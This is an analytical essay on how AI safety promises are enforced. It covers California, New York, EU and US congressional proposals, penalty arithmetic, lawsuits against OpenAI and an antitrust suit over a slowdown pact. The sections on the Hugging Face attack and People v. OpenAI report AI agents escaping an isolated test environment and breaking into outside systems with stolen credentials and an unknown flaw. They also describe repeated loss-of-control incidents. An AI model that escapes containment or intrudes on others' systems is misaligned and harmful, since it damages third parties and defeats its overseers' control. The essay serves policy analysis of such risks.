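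Auditors need checking too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by developers or by outsiders they chose. Two California bills tried to change this. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. SB 813 proposed *independent verification organizations*, government-approved private bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. An early version of SB 813 would also have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm from their models. That might have persuaded companies to volunteer, but it would have weakened the threat of lawsuits, one of the few existing reasons to be careful.

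Interest in outside assessment has since spread beyond California, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes. A New York State Senate bill would add outside verifiers to the RAISE Act and direct the new office to update the rules for them as the science and the supply of verifiers change.

### The European Union's Act and Code of Practice

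The EU's AI Act puts the basic duties in the law itself. Since August 2025, a company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU has had to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

These duties are too broad for an engineer to act on, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable levels of danger, decide which risks they would accept and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators before a release. The first two requirements address a weakness in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate,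 and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" that nobody could measure. But companies still choose their own danger levels under the Code, so two signatories can set different ones.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

The Act applies to Meta, which didn't sign the Code, as much as to the signatories, and breaking the Code doesn't automatically break the law. But a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while Meta has to show this some other way and can expect more questions from the European Commission. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

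The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or require the company to withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

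Another of its powers comes close to a true backstop. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make that offer binding. The developer then can't withdraw the offer by publishing a new policy and a justification, as it could in California. The Commission could presumably do the same with matching offers from several rivals, which would turn a reciprocal commitment into legal duties, though the Act doesn't specifically provide for this.

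The EU's rules also have gaps. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It may not have broken the law in either case, because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. But a regulator can make little use of its power to restrict models if it doesn't learn of the incidents that would justify restrictions.

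### The FRONTIER Act

In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let outsiders judge whether a framework is good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53, but the duties also depend on a company's size over the previous 36 months, which PolicyRisk's *HR9925* summarizes:

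- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would publish a framework, and an independent auditor would check every year whether it had complied.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce.

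According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifier would assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If a company's framework said only that it "may seek outside testing where appropriate", that wording would probably protect the company under SB 53, but a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could call it inadequate.

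It is less clear what would happen next. The government could impose emergency restrictions in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". A weak framework alone will rarely meet that test. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Without such measures, a developer could perhaps tolerate a bad assessment for some time, as Philadelphia Electric did with its ratings at Peach Bottom.

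OpenAI supports outside reviews of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks outside audits aren't enough and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. Senate negotiators were also working on a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

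None of this is close to becoming law. By early September, the FRONTIER Act had only been referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a vote in December on a combined package. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but as of 1 December it was still unclear what form their AI legislation would take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

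### Amodei's outline and a proposed ban

Anthropic has put forward two quite different proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the first, a draft bill that the company shared privately with members of Congress. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each developer and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing a disaster as large as those SB 53 covers. Even then, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block it, and no other agency could suspend the model.

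On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a more ambitious outline with five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access work inside each company, in the way that bank examiners work inside banks.
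4. A developer waits before using a more capable model to help build its successors, possibly for 60 to 90 days.
5. An agency can block models that cross capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train. This goes much further than the draft bill, since a company could have to stop before anyone showed that an accident was near. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. The draft bill would override some state rules on frontier AI, while the outline leaves states free to go further in most areas.

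The waiting period is the newest idea. Suppose a developer produces a more capable model every four months and immediately sets each one to work on the next. A 90-day wait would leave it about a month to use each model for that work before the next one arrived. During the wait, people could test the new model and improve the security around it. A company that waited alone would lose ground to its rivals, whose research would go on speeding up.

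InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait by itself. That is less than a quarter of even the shorter period it wants for everyone. The difference may reflect a cautious trial, but it also fits a company that will accept a bigger sacrifice if its rivals have to make it too. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model on its own, from November to January. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety or security by then.

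OpenAI published an essay a few hours after Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that the essay mentions no role for government and no means of enforcement. If both companies mean what they wrote, they roughly agree on what to promise but disagree about government enforcement.

Amodei still rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than he does. They have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar responded to the outline by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) reports. A ban would give every American developer the same rule, which no company could weaken by rewriting a policy. But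 it would be hard to decide when a model is too powerful, preferably before anyone finishes building it. Inspectors would need capability tests for that, so a ban would depend on much of the same testing and inspection as Amodei's thresholds.

### What a breach would cost

The table compares the main designs. For the two proposals, it describes what would happen if they became law.

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Can the government block a release? | In force |
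|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No express power | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | State office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No express power | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The law, with details in the Code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
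| FRONTIER Act | The developer, subject to an outside judgment of adequacy | Auditors and licensed verifiers | $1 million per violation per day | In an emergency | Not passed |
| Amodei's outline | The law and a government agency | The agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Blocking is the main sanction | Yes, and training too | An outline only |

For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $70 billion, New York's $3 million penalty would equal less than 23 minutes of revenue. A penalty of 3% of annual revenue would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

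Whether a fine deters this developer depends on what it would gain by breaking a promise. Suppose it has promised a four-week outside test, during which it would normally earn about $5.4 billion. If skipping the test and releasing early raised that by 5%, it would gain about $270 million before costs. A $1 million penalty would take back less than half a percent of the gain, even if the state were certain to catch the breach. California would have to count about 270 separate violations for its fines to match the gain.

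Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted 28 days could cost $28 million, or about a tenth of the gain. The daily penalty would be a serious deterrent only if it kept running long after the release. An EU fine of $2.1 billion would deter the breach if the company saw at least a 13% chance of having to pay it. But the EU bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company faces a smaller fine relative to its current turnover. If its turnover had been $20 billion the year before, the maximum would be $600 million, and the chance of having to pay would need to be about 45% to deter the breach.

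The 5% figure is a guess, and the real gain could be far larger if an early release won customers who stayed for years. Either way, the maximum penalties in California and New York are so small for the biggest developers that these laws have to work mostly through publicity.

### Blocking, exclusion and personal liability

A power to block a release doesn't depend on getting the size of a fine right. If a developer needs the evaluators' clearance to sell its model, skipping the test doesn't get the model to market sooner. Its rivals can also be more confident that it won't release early, which in an assurance game makes them more willing to keep their own promises.

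Enforcement depends heavily on what the government has to prove. Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of serious harm. If a developer had skipped its safety tests, the government might lack the evidence it needed to convince a judge. Amodei's outline handles this better because an agency could act when a model's safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. A ban on releasing untested models would be simpler still.

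Losing access to a market can also cost more than a fine. If the company with $70 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, about 55 days of exclusion would cost it as much as the $2.1 billion fine. But exclusion affects only what a company sells. The Commission can't stop a developer in California from training a model or using it internally, and the danger may arise from those activities if AI systems do more of the research.

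The fines in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules on general-purpose models fall mainly on companies, so an executive who decides to skip a test mostly risks shareholders' money. Under American securities law, the chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports since 2002, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Legislators could require a similar certification that an AI company carried out the tests in its framework.

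Personal liability could backfire if it made good people refuse safety jobs or led companies to write vaguer statements for their safety staff to sign. It also needs to fall on the people responsible. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the regulator fined individual operators, although the industry's own inspectors had traced the problem to corporate management.

AI companies can also face ordinary lawsuits, and Amodei argues in a passage Zvi quotes that "simply complying with AI legislation" shouldn't protect a company from liability. Damages for a large accident could far exceed any fine in these laws. But someone has to suffer harm first, and a company can't pay out more than it has.

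### Which designs bind rivals to the same standard

SB 53 and the RAISE Act can each impose quite different duties on two rivals. The EU does better because its basic duties apply to every developer in scope, including one that refuses to sign the Code. But as long as companies choose their own danger levels, a cautious signatory can't be sure that a rival will stop where it would.

The FRONTIER Act would hold all very large developers to one test of adequacy, but different verifiers would apply it. If one verifier accepted two weeks of outside testing and another insisted on four, a developer in a hurry would hire the first, and the second would lose business. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be generous before the 2008 financial crisis, because the issuers of the securities they rated paid them. Fathom responds that the government could revoke the license of a verifier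 whose work proved unreliable. That would help, but for rare catastrophes, proof of unreliability might come too late. The government could instead assign verifiers to developers or require all verifiers to use some of the same tests.

Thresholds set by an agency would do the most to bind rivals to the same promise, provided the agency could measure capabilities and safeguards reliably. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario in Gan's model, is wary of this approach. Its *How to pace the US frontier* says that risk-based rules would be ideal if officials applied them well, because companies would gain by choosing safer methods. But judging risk is subjective, so these rules are more exposed to an incompetent or malicious government. The group also describes requirements on how companies allocate computing power, which would be easier to measure. Amodei considered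 limits on computing power too, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

More fundamentally, Zvi can't see how to write the outline's requirement for risk reports so that an unwilling company would find it hard to game, and he doubts that tests and audits will have consequences unless the law spells them out. His criticism applies to most of these designs. A shared standard does little to keep rivals to their commitments if failing it leads only to another report.

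### Cost, scarce auditors and rules that age

Critics worry that strict laws would keep newcomers out. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte replies that the FRONTIER Act spares smaller developers by tying its duties to large investments in AI. Spending is probably a better measure than revenue, because investors can fund a frontier developer for years before it sells much. A $10 million audit would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that brought in $50 million a year. But if that company had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, the audit would add only 3% to its average annual spending.

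A shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuse, compares AI audits to bridge inspections in a country where only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. If each firm could do one inspection at a time, the three would complete four a year. Five frontier developers with two major models each would need ten. The shortage would then slow companies down for reasons unrelated to safety, and the established ones might book most of the appointments.

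The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office study the supply and independence of verifiers every year, and Illinois has put off its audits until 2028. Legislators could also set a deadline for each review, but they would then have to decide what happens if the reviewer misses it. Letting the release go ahead would put the public at risk, and holding it back would punish the company for the reviewer's delay. Government reviews, which Gottheimer prefers, wouldn't remove the problem, because an agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

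Detailed rules can also go out of date within months. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues against fixed rules and wants the law to keep its standard general while competing verifiers improve their methods. The EU similarly leaves the details to a Code that it can revise without amending the Act. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the size thresholds, but any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication, and developers could release several models in that time.

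A general standard stays current more easily but gives a developer less certainty about what its rivals have to do. Legislators could reduce this conflict by putting the duty to test and the power to block a release in the statute and letting an agency update the tests. Rivals would know that none of them could release a model without passing, even if the tests changed from one model to the next.

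## The first enforcement cases

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI later in 2026, but over a different matter and under much older laws.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first launch OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own policy required at this level. These safeguards protect against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities.

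The promise comes from a table of risks and safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no exception for models that can't work alone for long. But the risk listed in the other column is that such a model, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", could get around OpenAI's controls.

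OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

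The Midas Project seems to have the better reading, because a condition on a safeguard would normally appear next to the safeguard. OpenAI can answer that the safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighboring column, which arises only with autonomy. The text also weakens the Midas Project's case, because it requires these safeguards for large-scale use inside OpenAI and doesn't mention public release. OpenAI probably uses its own coding models heavily, but the state would have to prove it.

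The timing of OpenAI's narrower reading is more worrying than the wording, because OpenAI published it together with the model that the reading helped to clear. If that is acceptable, any company can call a promise ambiguous once it becomes inconvenient. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. An update would have been easy, since SB 53 lets a company amend its framework if it publishes a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

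The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of December, no public action over the model was known. The office may be investigating in private, or it may have decided that OpenAI's reading was reasonable. Rivals can't tell which, so they have learned little from the complaint about how strictly they must read their own frameworks.

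The Midas Project made further allegations in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). The compliance framework that OpenAI published in May puts each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project says OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-6 Astra or either version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said that it complies with the law and had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

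This complaint is simpler than the first because anyone can check whether the tiers appear in OpenAI's published reports. If OpenAI assigned them privately, the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them, and a court could settle that without judging how dangerous the models were.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents that ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased one, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes. The attack lasted about two and a half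 days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It disclosed the incident on 21 July. In a multistate letter two weeks later, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that the test environment was isolated.

Some critics thought the attack showed that OpenAI had broken a much bigger promise. In its Preparedness Framework, the company says it will halt further development of a model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. A model qualifies if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached this level. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about this claim.

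Even if Johnston is right, SB 53 might not have helped. The most demanding promise at issue, to halt development, was in OpenAI's older, voluntary framework, which California probably can't enforce.

### People v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

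International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two legal claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to the companies, public bodies and individuals who rely on the internet outweighs any benefit to society from unsafe testing.

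The complaint comes closest to enforcing a promise where it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It also alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

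According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could mislead, because OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases and, as International Business Times UK notes, nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state cites an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and a swarm of agents that allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

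The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The Los Angeles Times dates Bonta's subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK dates it to October. Both may be right, since the complaint mentions subpoenas in the plural. The complaint alleges that OpenAI sent back only a "smattering" of public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times, Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

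OpenAI's main public reply is that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says that since July it has published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions.

No court had ruled on either claim the day after the filing. In December the case was only weeks old, far too early to expect a judgment.

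### Why California used general law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but not SB 53, and neither of the two claims reported in the press is brought under SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and California courts let the state prove one by showing a violation of another statute.

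Bonta most likely relied on general law because of a gap in SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The disclosure gap is clear, since nobody died and the damage was far below a catastrophe. The enforcement gap is less clear, because a large developer's framework has to cover internal use, and breaking it is a violation even if nobody is harmed. If the "internal policies" in the complaint include firm promises from OpenAI's compliance framework, Bonta could perhaps have sued under SB 53 as well. If they are unpublished or voluntary policies, he probably couldn't.

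General law also offers better remedies. SB 53 provides civil penalties, while the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a company to change what it does. Bonta wants OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. If a judge agreed, promises that OpenAI could have rewritten would become legal duties, and OpenAI would have to go back to court to get out of them.

OpenAI itself asked California in August to close the gap by extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes to the law. The legislative session was almost over by then, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would monitor its models this way if the amendment failed. Hugging Face's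 chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI did.

### What $2,500 per violation could add up to

The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents and fined both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

A court might instead count the misleading statements, or the people they reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The developer in the earlier example, which gained $270 million by skipping a test, would lose that entire gain after 54,000 violations if the state could fine two entities for each one. A company with hundreds of millions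 of users could easily reach that number, but a judge would first have to accept that a blog post about safety testing should be treated like an advertisement for a medical product.

The state also seeks *disgorgement*, which would make OpenAI give up any profits it earned through the alleged misconduct. This is closer to the right remedy for a broken promise between rivals, because it takes away what the company gained by defecting. But it is hard to say how much OpenAI earned from weak monitoring in July, as opposed to everything else it did to build its models.

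### Punishing false statements about safety

Deception law can enforce a voluntary promise even if no statute tells the company what to do. Suppose a developer announces that staff watch every dangerous experiment around the clock. If nobody is watching at weekends, the announcement is false, and the state can act without proving that round-the-clock monitoring is the right standard, because the company set that standard itself. For its deception claim under the Unfair Competition Law, California has to show that the statement was likely to mislead the public, but doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie.

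Deception law works much better for statements about the present than for promises about the future. If a developer honestly promises in January to continue a monitoring program and announces in June that it will stop, it hasn't deceived anyone. It risks a deception claim only if it stops quietly and leaves the promise on its website. The law can't do much about an open retreat like Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause. It mostly helps against secret breaches, which are also the ones rivals can't answer by retaliating.

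Vague language also limits enforcement. Courts usually treat a claim like "we take safety seriously" as *puffery*, praise too general for anyone to rely on, whereas "we test in an isolated environment" is specific enough to be false. A company therefore has the same reason to be vague in its public statements as it does in its SB 53 framework.

Nike's experience suggests that this worry is realistic. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist used California law to accuse the company of making false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed, even though Nike had made the statements in documents such as press releases and letters. The threat of liability then led Nike to hold back its annual report on corporate responsibility. The parties settled in 2003, and Nike published its next report in 2005.

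AI developers can't go silent as easily, because SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish a framework and a report on each new model. They can still say less in those documents, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute may encourage them to, since OpenAI got into trouble over a fairly specific requirement and defended itself by calling the wording ambiguous.

Bonta's suit also includes public nuisance and unfair practice claims, which don't depend on what the company said. If he wins on those grounds, a developer that had promised nothing would face the same liability as one that had published a long safety policy, and would gain less by keeping quiet. If he wins only on the misleading statements, the safest response for OpenAI's rivals would be to say less about safety.

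### Other inquiries and suits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is conducting an industry-wide inquiry that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. It is the broadest government action against the developers so far. But Myrow points out that FTC investigations can take years, and an inquiry can end without a case.

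Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) summarizes the state's allegations as deceptive practices in the launch of ChatGPT and disregard for safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman personally, so an executive could be liable as well as the company. The state later moved for an order barring development without outside oversight. Such an order would go further than the changes California wants and come close to the oversight that Congress has so far failed to legislate.

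At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press. They allege, among other things, that the chatbot harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. These suits are mainly about the product people use, so we can learn little from them about promises on testing. They do show that state attorneys general are willing to sue a frontier developer, and they add to OpenAI's legal costs. Fifteen states have separately demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, and such a demand is often an early step towards a case.

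Private groups have also gone to court. A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, arguing that the company "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so private suits must rely on other laws. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. A nonprofit can sometimes meet that test by citing staff time spent responding to the problem, but it may have to litigate this point before a judge considers the company's conduct.

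On 12 November another group of nonprofits sued five developers and asked for one court order that would bind them all. This suit is the only one designed to address rivalry between developers. If all five had to meet the same conditions on the same day, none would fall behind the others by complying. But the plaintiffs would still have to prove a case against each company, and the evidence would presumably be much weaker against a developer whose agents never attacked anyone.

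OpenAI has also made promises directly to state officials. According to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation. The campaign thinks the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. An attorney general is in a better position to insist on a promise they negotiated than on one a company published on its blog. But the attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI needed their permission, and the concessions don't bind Anthropic, Google or xAI.

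### Detection, delay and one defendant

Outside organizations, not the state, detected both of the main alleged breaches. The Midas Project found one by comparing OpenAI's public documents, and Hugging Face found the other when it noticed that somebody was attacking it. Detection by a victim won't help when a broken promise has no victim, such as when a company cuts a safety test short. When Bonta's office announced the suit, it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, and it is still looking for more.

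The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, a serious commitment for one case, but they depend on OpenAI for most of the evidence. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account of what happened, because the state can demand documents and testimony through *discovery*. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private. An inspector inside the company would have seen some of the evidence in July, without a lawsuit.

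Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is quick for a case of this size. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during those four months. A judgment could take far longer. A public nuisance case by California local governments against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Bonta could ask a judge for a temporary order much sooner, but even a one-year delay would span several generations of models.

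OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out has some basis. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web, and California isn't known to have sued either of them. But the state has reasonable grounds for starting with OpenAI, including the scale of the attack and the company's alleged refusal to answer questions. An office with limited staff also can't pursue every company at once.

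The choice still affects competition. Suppose a judge orders OpenAI to build test environments that add three weeks to the development of each model. Its rivals could keep using weaker environments and release their models three weeks sooner. They may spend the three weeks anyway if they expect to be sued next, and Myrow suggests that an order against OpenAI could lead them to expect this. They have less reason to spend the time if they conclude that the state can afford only one such case at a time.

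None of these cases concerns a promise between developers. OpenAI published its frameworks for the public and the state, not for its rivals. To get the same protection for a reciprocal commitment, companies would have to put it in documents that an attorney general can enforce, and the attorney general would have to be willing to sue whichever company broke it first.

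## Where government forbids, declines or cannot reach

American competition law may prohibit AI developers from agreeing to slow down together, the most ambitious promise they have discussed. If it does, even a willing attorney general can't enforce that promise. The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, and American officials have little power over a developer that trains its models in China.

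### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, which courts take to mean unreasonable ones. Courts usually apply the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. But some agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice between these tests to decide a case about pacing AI development.

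If four developers agree to train new models more slowly, their customers get improvements later. A court could see this as a limit on output and might find it illegal even if the developers had good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their agreement not to compete on price by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already chosen competition. Developers who told a judge that competition in AI was too dangerous would be making much the same argument, though the stakes would be higher.

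Rivals run less antitrust risk when they share technical safety information. Mondaq cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyberattacks and defenses. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped from a test environment, Anthropic can fix its own environment without learning OpenAI's prices or launch dates. Discussing model capabilities, release timing or investment in training is riskier.

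This is awkward for embedded evaluators. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they could help companies keep to a shared pace only by telling a company's rivals how advanced its secret models are. An evaluator could perhaps tell a government agency instead, or publish only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold.

### Buist v. Anthropic

When Amodei proposed the slowdown, he wrote that the government didn't have to take part in the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

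On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now called. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, who they say will get less for their money if the models improve more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

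The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when leading labs acknowledged in a signed statement "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

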